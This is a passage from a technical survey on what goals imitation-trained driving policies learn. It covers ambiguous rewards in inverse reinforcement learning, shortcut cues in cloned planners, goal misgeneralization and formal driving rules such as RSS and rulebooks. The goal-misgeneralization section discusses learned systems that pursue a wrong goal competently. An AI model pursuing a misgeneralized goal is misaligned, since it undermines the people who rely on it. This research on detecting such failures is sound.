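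| | Braking: reward plus later value | Driving on | Probability of braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A, dry | $-0.36 + 0 = -0.36$ | $-1.20$ | $0.70/(0.70+0.30) = 0.70$ |
| Reward B, dry | $-2.36 + 2 = -0.36$ | $-1.20$ | $0.70/(0.70+0.30) = 0.70$ |
| Reward A, ice | $-0.36 + 0 = -0.36$ | $-1.20$ | $0.70/(0.70+0.30) = 0.70$ |
| Reward B, ice | $-2.36 + 1 = -1.36$ | $-1.20$ | $0.26/(0.26+0.30) = 0.46$ |

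Driving on dry roads could never distinguish these rewards, but they describe different drivers. A driver with reward A prefers braking for its own sake and doesn't care whether the car stops. A driver with reward B dislikes braking but wants the car to be stopped, and on ice often decides that a 50% chance of stopping isn't worth braking for.

The difference on ice arises because reward B's penalty of 2 applies to pressing the brake. If it applied to coming to a halt instead, it would cancel the value of being stopped on any surface, and the driver would brake 70% of the time on ice too. Reward terms that always cancel like this are called potential shaping, and they leave the best policy unchanged in every environment. On a dry road, pressing the brake and coming to a halt always go together, so we can't tell from the recordings which of them the penalty applies to.

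The probabilities for ice assume a driver who knows the road is icy and chooses a new response accordingly. A frozen policy may instead brake as it would on a wet road, because ice and water look the same on its camera, or it may brake as often as the recorded drivers did on ice. So braking 70% of the time on ice would not be evidence that the car has reward A.

### Rewards that explain too easily

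In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell set out to characterise all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, under which every way of driving is equally good. Ng and Russell therefore preferred a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

The maximum-entropy model excludes the all-zero reward in a different way. If the reward were zero everywhere, a maximum-entropy driver at the yellow light would brake half the time, so under this model a driver who brakes 70% of the time must have a nonzero reward. But this inference assumes that drivers make mistakes in one particular way, choosing an option less often the worse it is. Real drivers also make systematic mistakes. If most of them underestimate how far a car travels before it stops, they will follow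 too closely, and the inferred reward will wrongly favor being close to the car in front.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person's behaviour into a reward and a decision procedure that turns rewards into actions, which may be more or less rational. If nothing is known about the procedure, any reward is compatible with any behaviour. For example, someone who always stops at yellow lights may want to stop and act rationally on that preference, may want to run the light but always choose the action that defeats that aim, or may have no preference and stop out of habit.

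Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify a driver's reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward and the procedure that turns it into actions. Reversing both parts of any sensible explanation, so that a driver who seeks safety well becomes one who seeks danger badly, adds almost nothing to that length. Explaining the driving as habit takes an even shorter program, because it only has to describe the behaviour. Watching the driver in more environments doesn't help either, because the reversed explanation predicts the same actions in all of them.

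The simplicity argument is partly informal, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one. They argue that people's confidence that careful drivers aren't trying to crash comes from assumptions people share about each other rather than from the driving data. They call such assumptions normative and think any method for inferring goals has to include some.

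When a person runs a red light, we can call it a mistake because we already believe that people want to avoid crashes. It is less clear that we can assume a cloned network has such a goal. If it runs a red light, it may prefer to stop but have made an error, or it may have no preference about stopping. The network also copies the drivers' mistakes, and the training loss does not distinguish them from the rest of the driving.

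### When the ambiguity does harm

Some of this ambiguity makes no practical difference. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test under which the ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data give the same answer for the reward's intended use.

The ambiguity in the reward doesn't matter for finding the best policy in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that a maximum-entropy policy determines the reward except for two kinds of change. The first is potential shaping. The second is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same, which includes setting any reward for outcomes that never occur. Neither changes the best policy as long as the environment stays the same, so an engineer can use either reward A or reward B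 for driving on dry roads.

Predicting behaviour in a new environment can fail badly. On a dry road, a car that brakes never slides through the junction, so the data place no limit on the reward for doing so. Adding a penalty of 10 for sliding through to reward A leaves the policy for dry roads unchanged. On ice, the penalty lowers the average reward for braking by 5, and the probability of braking falls from 70% to about 2%. A bonus of 10 instead would raise it to more than 99%. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever an action's consequences differ between the old environment and the new one, the data may place no limit on its average reward in the new one. The result requires that rewards can depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself.

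Other kinds of data can narrow down the reward function further. People can compare short clips of driving and choose the better one, and Aurora uses a form of this for situations too rare to appear in human driving. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons, with a known pattern of human error, would determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. If the environment has only dry roads, the comparisons would still not determine the reward for braking and sliding, so people would also have to compare clips of cars on ice.

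Using a reward to identify what a car is trying to do is more demanding than using it to copy or predict driving. A regulator asking whether the car's objective favors being stopped would get opposite answers from Rewards A and B, even though both predict the same behavior on dry roads. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice models, makes the same distinction, noting that two methods can produce the same policy while giving the reward different meanings.

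### Narrowing the choice

One remedy is to observe the same drivers in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, provided that the drivers have the same reward in both and that actions have sufficiently different effects. In the yellow-light example, recordings on ice would distinguish the two rewards. If the drivers brake 46% of the time there, reward B fits and reward A doesn't.

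A second environment also lets us test the claim that a policy has a reward. Some reward always fits a policy in one environment, but there may be none that fits it in two or more. Suppose that drivers brake 70% of the time on dry roads and 46% on ice, and that braking on a wet road works three times out of four. The model then predicts that they brake 59% of the time on wet roads. If they brake 80% of the time instead, no single reward of this form explains their driving. An engineer could run the same check on a cloned policy by comparing its output in dry, wet and icy scenes. A policy that passed would behave as if it had one reward on all three surfaces, which is much more than the theorem guarantees for every policy.

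Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for choosing the environments in which watching the expert will reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They tested it in small artificial worlds with 20 states and five actions, where the expert followed a known reward. After 100 demonstrations, they measured how much reward each method lost in the worst of 1,000 new environments. The table gives this loss (lower is better) for two sets of training environments, one with similar differences between all the environments and one with irregular differences.

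| Method | Even differences | Irregular differences |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned from chosen environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward learned from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the expert, as we would expect if much of that reward was arbitrary. Rewards learned from several well-chosen environments did much better than copying. But the method had advantages that nobody has with real traffic, because the expert had one fixed reward and made errors of exactly the kind the model assumes, and the researchers could calculate the best policy for each new environment. Villin and colleagues also prove that some error remains whenever a new environment depends on parts of the reward that none of the training environments revealed.

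The other remedy is to assume something about the form of the reward, for instance that only outcomes matter and pressing a pedal has no reward of its own. Being stopped must then be worth 0.85 more than going through the light, and the driver would brake 60% of the time on ice. This answer is definite and differs from both A and B, but it depends on the assumption, and real drivers probably dislike braking hard whatever the outcome. Cao and colleagues also show that for many policies no reward based only on outcomes exists.

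Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that can change over time, which leaves even more freedom in choosing a reward that fits a policy. They think finding just any such reward isn't particularly meaningful, so they suggest choosing the one that changes least often or uses the fewest features, and give algorithms for both. A preference for simple rewards seems sensible for drivers whose aims are fairly stable. But Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because a reward and its opposite are equally simple.

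### Improving a policy with its own implied reward

An implied reward can be useful even if it isn't anybody's real goal. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, clone a policy, calculate a reward from it, and then use that reward to improve the policy through reinforcement learning. The reward is

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{p(a \mid s)}$$

where $p$ gives every action the same probability and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. With $\alpha = 1$, braking at the yellow light gets $\log(0.7/0.5) = 0.34$ and driving on gets $\log(0.3/0.5) = -0.51$. These are the numbers from reward A with a constant added.

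A policy can improve by pursuing a reward for which it is already optimal, because the demonstrations don't cover every situation. Watson and colleagues use a network designed to treat all actions as equally likely in unfamiliar situations, so the reward there is zero, while expert-like actions in familiar situations earn a positive reward. Reinforcement learning, with a smaller bonus for randomness than the one used to calculate the reward, then teaches the policy to get back to familiar situations. A car that has drifted towards the edge of its lane, for example, would learn to return to the part of the road where people drive. With an ordinary network, both the policy and the reward calculated from it can be arbitrary outside the training data.

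In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026), Scherer, Watson and colleagues applied the method to pi-0.5, a large robot-control model. On a simulated task requiring precise insertion, the model's success rate rose from 14% to 92%. A real robot arm learned to push a cube along a track almost perfectly after about 28 minutes of practice. The original model, trained on a similar amount of extra human demonstration, succeeded about half the time. The method made no significant progress on a long assembly task, and neither paper tested it on driving.

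These results show that an implied reward contains usable information about how to recover from errors, but not that it is what the demonstrators wanted. Watson and colleagues say they aren't trying to find the true reward, which would usually require demonstrations from a second environment. Scherer and colleagues add that the method reinforces the demonstrators' flaws, such as hesitation. If the recorded drivers hesitated at junctions, the implied reward would favor hesitating there.

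### One reward for many drivers

All these methods assume that the demonstrations come from someone with a single reward. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one "collective utility function" to 25 taxi drivers, and a carmaker may pool recordings from thousands of people.

Suppose one driver brakes at 99% of yellow lights and another at 41%, and the data contain equal numbers of lights from each. Together they brake 70% of the time. The cautious driver's reward for braking is 4.60 higher than the reward for driving on, while the other driver's is 0.36 lower. The pooled data imply a difference of 0.85, which matches neither driver. It is also well below the average of their two differences, 2.12, which would lead a driver to brake 89% of the time.

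The mismatch grows over a longer drive. Suppose 70% of drivers always brake at yellow lights and 30% never do. A policy that uses only the current scene brakes at each light with probability 0.7, so over two lights it brakes once and drives through once 42% of the time, which none of the recorded drivers ever did. A policy with a memory of the last few minutes could match the drivers better by continuing in the style it started with, but its implied reward would then differ from one drive to the next.

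Fitting a separate reward to each driver would avoid the problem, and Ziebart and colleagues suggest learning individual preferences for personal route recommendations. Pooling also makes it less useful to watch people in several environments, because that method requires the reward to be the same in all of them. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that an inferred reward can reflect who was selected into the data. If cautious people stay at home when the roads are icy, the recordings on ice come mostly from bolder drivers. An analyst could find a reward that fits both these recordings and the ones from dry roads, but it would describe a driver who cares less about stopping than most of the people in the data.

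## Which cues do imitation-trained drivers actually follow?

An implied reward summarises how often drivers brake, but not what they brake for. The recordings used to train a cloned policy don't label the reason either. Suppose that whenever a pedestrian steps out, the recordings show the pedestrian, a driver pressing the brake, and a brake light coming on. The network can predict the braking from the pedestrian or from the light, and if both predict it equally well, the training loss is the same whichever cue it uses. Researchers call it causal confusion when a policy relies on a cue that accompanied the expert's action but didn't cause it.

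### Cues that work only in the recordings

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine two networks trained to imitate the same recordings of a driver. One receives an image of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training loss, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, but when it drives, the light comes on only if the car is already braking.

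Testing on held-out recordings wouldn't reveal the mistake, because drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, and any trace of the last action therefore helps predict the next one in every recording. When the policy drives, the trace comes from its own actions instead of an expert's.

The brake-light car is an illustration, and de Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They added the expert's previous action to the policy's input, which in the games meant showing it as a small symbol on the screen. Policies with and without the previous action had the same architecture and demonstrations, and all of them predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. But the policies that received the previous action needed far more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they played worse even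 though they predicted the expert's moves more accurately.

De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far and had about twice as many collisions.

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue that the misleading cue is very often the previous action, which a network can work out by comparing two successive images. Their example is a car waiting at a red light. Suppose a one-minute recording has ten decisions a second, and the light turns green halfway through. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action makes one error in 600 decisions. A policy that responds to the light but misreads it 1% of the time makes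 about six. Training on this recording favours the first policy, even though it would never move off.

Wen and colleagues looked for such copying in six simulated robots. They trained a small network to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine, and compared its error on the expert's actions with that on the clone's. The error was smaller for the clone in every case, by a factor of about eight for a hopping robot and nearly 40 for a humanoid. Clones whose actions were more predictable from their past actions tended to perform worse. One walking robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement.

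In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, Santana and colleagues found that some cars stopped and didn't restart. Their policy received a camera image, the car's speed and a route command, and learned to imitate an expert driving program in the CARLA simulator. In the recordings of that program, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary at the next moment, so the policy learned to associate low speed with no throttle. The researchers called this the inertia problem, and attributed a failed drive to it if the car ran out of time after standing still for at least eight seconds without using the throttle.

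The share of drives in which the car failed to restart rose as training data increased from 2 to 100 hours, and 10 hours gave the best overall results in most conditions. Training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well encouraged it to learn visual signs of motion. This added training raised the success rate from 66% to 90% in an unfamiliar town without traffic, but some cars still failed to restart.

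*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes the causal diagnosis. It describes a similar "latching" effect, in which a car that begins to brake keeps braking, but attributes it mainly to the policy's own actions changing the situations it meets. On this view, developers should measure that change and correct for it. Causal confusion in the strict sense arises when the expert acted on something the policy can't observe, and then even unlimited recordings wouldn't be enough. Codevilla and colleagues' result is compatible with the paper's account, because their extra hours were more of the same expert driving and didn't show the policy what to do in the situations its own actions created.

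### Good scores without cameras

A car's speed and recent motion are also strong cues in tests that compare a plan with a recorded human drive. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network without camera or lidar data, using only 21 numbers that described the car's recent path, speed, acceleration and route command. On nuScenes, a set of about 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore, its plans were on average 0.29 metres from the human's path, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading camera-based planner. VAD's plans had two or three fewer collisions out of 4,819 cases. Zhai and colleagues call their network an impractical toy that couldn't drive on a real road.

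The toy example shows that a planner can pass the test without looking at the road, but it doesn't show that planners with cameras ignore their camera input. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do directly, by altering VAD's inputs, in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*

| Input to VAD | Average distance from the human's path | Object-detection score |
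|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.37 m | 45.5 |
| All cameras blank | 0.46 m | 0 |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 45.5 |
| Speed reading set to zero | 6.16 m | 45.5 |
| Speed reading set to 100 m/s | 208 m | 45.5 |

Any planner that receives half the true speed will probably plan a shorter path, so the large errors with false speed readings are unsurprising. The result with blank cameras is more worrying, because VAD's plans hardly changed even though it could no longer detect a single object. The cameras did make some difference, since the share of plans that crossed a kerb rose from 2.5% to 3.7% without them. But Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually right.

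This shortcut fails once the policy has to drive. On *DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark that recreates real traffic in simulation, a network built to Zhai and colleagues' design succeeded on only 1% of drives. Another proposal, from *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025), is to change the architecture. The paper attributes the shortcut to networks that mix the car's speed into their representation of the scene too early, which lets the planner bypass the scene. Its design keeps the two apart until a later stage.

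### Steering for the next point on the route

Planners in CARLA often receive their route as a series of target points, which are map coordinates in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) investigated why such planners rarely drifted off the road, even though the planners had learned only from recordings of good driving. They trained two versions of a planner called TransFuser, one with target points and one with commands such as "turn right". The version with target points completed 84% of its routes on average, compared with 56% for the version with commands.

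Jaeger and colleagues then forced cars out of their lane. The planned path bent towards the nearest target point, which brought the car back to the centre of the lane and corrected its accumulated errors. In the recordings, the expert always drove through these points, so steering towards them reliably matched the expert. But when the next point lay beyond a bend, some planners cut the corner and drove into the oncoming lane. In one such case, TransFuser's own map of the road was quite accurate, but its planned path didn't follow it.

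Better perception has not removed this reliance on target points. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) found that a stronger descendant of TransFuser still steered aggressively towards a target point in the next lane, ignoring hazards. It did the same when the point was inside a solid obstacle. If the point was far away or in an unusual place, such as behind the car on a roundabout, the planned path broke into disconnected pieces.

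Nguyen and colleagues blame the way the network received its route. A single point doesn't specify how to make a complicated manoeuvre, and the network added it at a late stage, where it could override information about the scene. They moved the point to an earlier stage and then supplied three points instead of one. On a benchmark of long routes, the first change raised the driving score from 34 to 41, and the second raised it to 42. The new planner also strayed from its route more often, because it no longer steered back to the target points after a mistake.

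### Shortcuts in recent planners

Newer benchmarks score safety and progress rather than similarity to a human's path, and simple shortcuts do worse on them. On NAVSIM, which evaluates four-second plans in a simplified simulation, a network that receives only the car's motion and route command scores 66.4 out of 100. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) took a planner that scores 93.7 with cameras and replaced its view of the current scene with stored representations of up to ten earlier drives past the same place. After some further training, it scored 91.1.

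The memories contained the road layout and how busy the place usually is, but not the traffic at that moment. The planner compensated by driving more cautiously where traffic was likely. When it stopped at a red light, the car was usually already braking when the test began. Löwens and colleagues had retrained the planner to use memories and didn't test whether the original ignored traffic, so the result is about what a planner needs to do well on NAVSIM. The same substitution hurt performance much more on two closed-loop benchmarks.

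A driving model can also score well in closed-loop tests while following odd cues. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) built a planner that receives a list of objects instead of images, so that they could move or delete objects one at a time. The planner set a record for learned planners on one CARLA benchmark. At roadworks, however, it responded to the traffic cones and ignored the warning sign in front of them. If the cones were missing, it drove at the sign, and if the roadworks were in the opposite lane, it swerved as though they were in its own. All the roadworks in its training data had looked alike. The same team later tested seven recent driving models on new kinds of scenario and reported strong shortcut learning among them (*Fail2Drive*; Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026).

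Adding a language model may not stop a driving system from relying on shortcuts. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) acknowledges that such models have improved closed-loop driving, but argues that standard driving scores can't show whether the gains come from causal reasoning or from new language-based shortcuts.

### Why rare situations are learned worst

A shortcut and the real cause usually lead to the same action, so only unusual scenes provide a training signal that favors one over the other. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, an essay published by the driving-technology company Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that networks learn very slowly from such scenes.

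Their argument starts from the fact that common situations often have several right answers. Behind a parked van, some drivers wait and others pass. Even if the network already has the proportions right, each new example pushes it towards whatever that particular driver did. These pushes cancel out on average, but they still jostle the network's settings at random. A rare situation that appears with probability $p$ gives a consistent push, but only about $pT$ times in $T$ training steps. Random pushes accumulate in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, and if they are spread over $d$ dimensions, only about $\sqrt{T/d}$ falls in the direction that matters for the rare case. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

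$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}} = p\sqrt{Td}$$

This ratio has to reach roughly 1 before the network learns the rare case reliably, which takes about $1/(dp^2)$ steps. With $d = 1{,}000$, a situation that makes up one example in 100,000 needs about 10 million steps, during which it appears 100 times. Rarer situations need more appearances as well as a longer wait for each one, so a situation ten times rarer has to appear 1,000 times, which takes a billion steps.

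Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua extend this to a range of rare situations. If their frequencies fall off slowly enough, the error shrinks only as $T^{-0.1}$, so reducing it a hundredfold takes $10^{20}$ times as much data.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua derive these figures for a toy network with one hidden layer. Its rare examples can have arbitrary answers, so learning one need not help with another. On real roads it can help, since braking for a fallen tree has much in common with braking for a parked lorry. Developers can also show rare scenes more often, which raises $p$. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that end-to-end learning could still work, and that they are criticizing the strategy of simply collecting more data. Mobileye has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the essay ends with a pointer to the company's own approach to the problem.

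Even if the exact rates don't carry over to real networks, some of the scenes that would expose a shortcut are very rare in recordings. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) searched nuScenes for moments when a car was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed. They found only a handful, because human drivers normally slow down or change lanes well before that.

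### Wrong goal or poor generalisation?

When a car steers for a target point and hits something on the way, it may have learned the wrong goal of reaching that point. Or it may have no goal, only a response that suited the recordings but not the new scene. The remedy depends on which is true. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of the world should make an incompetent system safer, but could make a system with the wrong goal more dangerous, because it would pursue that goal more competently.

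In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) offer a test for whether a system has learned a wrong goal. They describe a simulated agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that chose a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past obstacles and kept losing points. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. They count only the first failure as a wrong goal. To meet their definition, the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would make it do the task well, and it must perform some other non-trivial task almost perfectly.

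This definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally, and it covers any learning method, including behaviour cloning. It may be hard to apply, though. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that goal failures and capability failures are difficult to separate in supervised learning, which includes behaviour cloning.

The copycat and inertia failures don't look like the result of wrong goals. Standing still is the only task that a car stuck at a green light performs perfectly, and calling that its goal predicts nothing more than saying that the car repeats its last action.

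Cercola and colleagues tested Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model that produces written reasoning and a planned path, on simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. The car hit the obstacle in 58% of the model's plans. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity, almost always classified correctly whether the obstacle was there, so the information had reached the network. But removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

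Cercola and colleagues then added a term that penalised paths running past a safe stopping point, without retraining the network. In 24 simulated drives where the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle, collisions fell from 13 to none. They conclude that the model was already able to produce safe braking. This partly supports Shah and colleagues' first condition, although some of the improvement came from the added term pushing the path back directly. The second condition is not met. The unaided model slowed by about 2 metres a second, which doesn't fit the most obvious wrong goal, "keep going at the same speed". It seems to have responded too weakly to the obstacle rather than pursued a different goal.

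Target-point following is the best candidate for a wrong goal, because cars steered towards the point from many positions, including ones the expert never reached. But the failures that Nguyen and colleagues describe are evidence against it. A car whose goal was to reach the point should avoid obstacles that would stop it from getting there, and should be able to plan a path to a point behind it. The habit works over short, clear distances and fails elsewhere, as we would expect from a steering response learned on routes where the next point was usually close and ahead.

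An experiment could more clearly distinguish a goal of reaching the target point from a steering response to it. Engineers could put the point in the next lane, with a parked car in between and enough room to drive around it. A system with the goal of reaching the point should go around the parked car, possibly after waiting, and should change its path if they move it. A system with only a steering response should head straight for the point. The engineers would first have to check that the system passes the same parked car when that car is in the system's own lane and the target point is straight ahead. Otherwise, a failure to go around could just mean that the system can't get around obstacles.

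## Can the goal be written from outside, as rules the driving must satisfy?

A regulator can write rules for what the driving must and must not do, such as keeping a safe distance, and check whether the car follows them without first settling whether it is pursuing a target point. Such a behavioural specification doesn't refer to the network's internals, so the same one can apply to a conventional planner, a cloned policy or a human driver. Engineers have written specifications as formulas for particular situations, as statements in temporal logic, and as ranked lists of rules.

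### A formula for the following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed the best-known formula of this kind as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model developed at Mobileye. No car can guarantee that it will avoid every accident. For example, a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop the others from hitting it. RSS therefore requires only that a car never cause an accident and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by other drivers.

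One of its five basic rules is not to hit anyone from behind. Suppose the car in front suddenly brakes at up to $a_{\max,brake}$. The car behind takes $\rho$ seconds to react. In the worst case it accelerates at $a_{\max,accel}$ during that time, and then it brakes at a rate of at least $a_{\min,brake}$. If the rear car is travelling at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max,accel}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\max,accel})^2}{2a_{\min,brake}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max,brake}}$$

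or zero if this comes out negative.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h). The rear car takes one second to react, accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car may brake at 8 m/s². While reacting, the rear car covers 20 metres at its original speed and 1 more by accelerating. It is then moving at 22 metres a second and needs up to $22^2/8 = 60.5$ metres to stop. The front car can stop in $20^2/16 = 25$ metres. The safe gap is therefore $20 + 1 + 60.5 - 25 = 56.5$ metres.

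The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows for the same two cars.

| Assumption changed | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| Reaction time of 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Rear car can count on only 3 m/s² | 76.7 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 81.5 m |

The last row covers every possible case, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally if every driver treated the car in front as if it were standing still. A smaller gap lets the car keep up with traffic, but the car can crash if the one in front brakes harder than the formula allows for. They argue that regulators should set these numbers, because the numbers determine what each driver may assume about the others.

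If the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car must keep its acceleration within the limit for $\rho$ seconds, then brake at $a_{\min,brake}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that follows this rule will never hit the car in front. Before any collision, there must be a first moment when the gap becomes too short. By the definition of $d_{\min}$, the required response from that moment leads either to a safe gap or to a standstill without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next such moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for driving in a line with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, and extends the guarantee to code generated from the model.

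These proofs assume that the car follows the rule. To find out whether a cloned policy does, someone has to test the policy or check its output on the road.

The proofs also take the braking figures as given. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examine what happens when engineers aren't sure of those figures. Assuming the worst about the road surface and both cars can make the rule very restrictive, and in some situations the rule can't guarantee safety at all. Conditions that change during hard braking are especially difficult. For instance, if the rear car reaches a patch of ice halfway through its stop, it can no longer brake at the assumed rate.

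### From a rule to a margin

The formula gives a safe gap for one moment, but a specification has to cover a whole drive. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, does this with operators such as "always", written $G$, and "eventually", written $F$. If $d(t)$ is the actual gap at time $t$, "always keep the safe distance" becomes

$$G\big(d(t) \geq d_{\min}(t)\big)$$

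This statement is either true or false of a given drive. The logic also gives it a score, called its robustness, which for this rule is the smallest amount by which the actual gap exceeds the safe one:

$$\text{margin} = \min_t\,\big[d(t) - d_{\min}(t)\big]$$

A positive margin means the car kept the rule throughout, and a negative margin gives the size of the worst violation. For an "eventually" rule, the margin is the maximum over time instead of the minimum, because the car needs to satisfy the condition only once.

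Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, one 62 metres behind the other. The front car brakes at 4 m/s² for one second, then continues at 16 m/s. The rear car starts braking half a second after the front car does, also at 4 m/s², and stops braking when their speeds match.

| Time | Speed of rear car | Speed of front car | Gap | Safe gap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 62 m | 56.5 m | +5.5 m |
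| 1 s | 20 m/s | 16 m/s | 60 m | 65.5 m | −5.5 m |
| 1.5 s | 20 m/s | 16 m/s | 58 m | 65.5 m | −7.5 m |
| 2.5 s | 16 m/s | 16 m/s | 56 m | 41.5 m | +14.5 m |

The margin for the drive is −7.5 metres, so the car broke the rule "always keep the safe distance". It didn't break RSS, because it was braking at the required rate within a second of the gap becoming too short, which happened after about 0.52 seconds. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2020) translates RSS into temporal logic as a duty to respond properly once the gap is unsafe. A careful driver can fulfil that duty and still break the safe-distance rule whenever someone ahead slows down.

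A margin is also useful for finding failures. Hekmatnejad and colleagues run a car in simulation while a search program varies the other vehicles' positions and movements to look for the drive with the lowest margin. If the margin falls from 5 metres to 2, the search is getting closer to a failure, whereas a pass-or-fail result would give it no guidance until it found a failure by chance. The search needs only the resulting drive, so it works on a neural network as well as on a hand-written planner.

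Margins are harder to use when several rules apply at once. The logic scores "keep the distance and stay below the speed limit" by the smaller of the two margins, which means comparing metres with kilometres an hour. Rescaling them to a common unit amounts to choosing weights, as in a conventional cost function. The engineer also needs a way to specify which rule takes priority when the car can't satisfy both.

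### Ranking the rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) ranks the rules instead of weighting them. In this system, developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy, a rule is a function that gives each possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. The score for speeding might be the time spent above the limit, and the score for hitting a person might be the kinetic energy transferred to their body. If a violation is unavoidable, the car can still choose the least bad one.

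A rulebook is a set of such rules ranked by priority, though some pairs of rules may be unranked. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, there is a higher-ranking rule that $x$ violates less. For example, if "don't collide" outranks "don't cross the double line", a car that can't stop in time for an obstacle crosses the line to avoid it.

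The table adapts one of Censi and colleagues' examples, which is close to the case of the parked van. In the table, 1 means a violation and 0 means compliance.

| Path | Blocked by the van | Leaves the lane | Too close to the van | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the van | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Short |
| Swing out | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longer |
| Swing out wide | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

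Suppose not getting blocked ranks highest and path length lowest, with lane keeping and clearance in between, unranked against each other. Staying behind the van is then the worst option, and swinging out is better than swinging out wide. The ranking doesn't determine whether the car should squeeze past or swing out. The car swings out if the developer ranks clearance above lane keeping, and squeezes past if the developer ranks them the other way. Censi and colleagues leave such gaps on purpose, so that a national rulebook can settle the important conflicts and each company or region can fill in the rest without overturning those choices.

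When rules are ranked rather than weighted, no amount of compliance with a lower rule can make up for violating a higher one. This suits collision avoidance, but it can give odd results among lower-ranked rules. For example, if lane keeping outranks comfort, the car will brake as sharply as it must to keep one wheel from touching the line.

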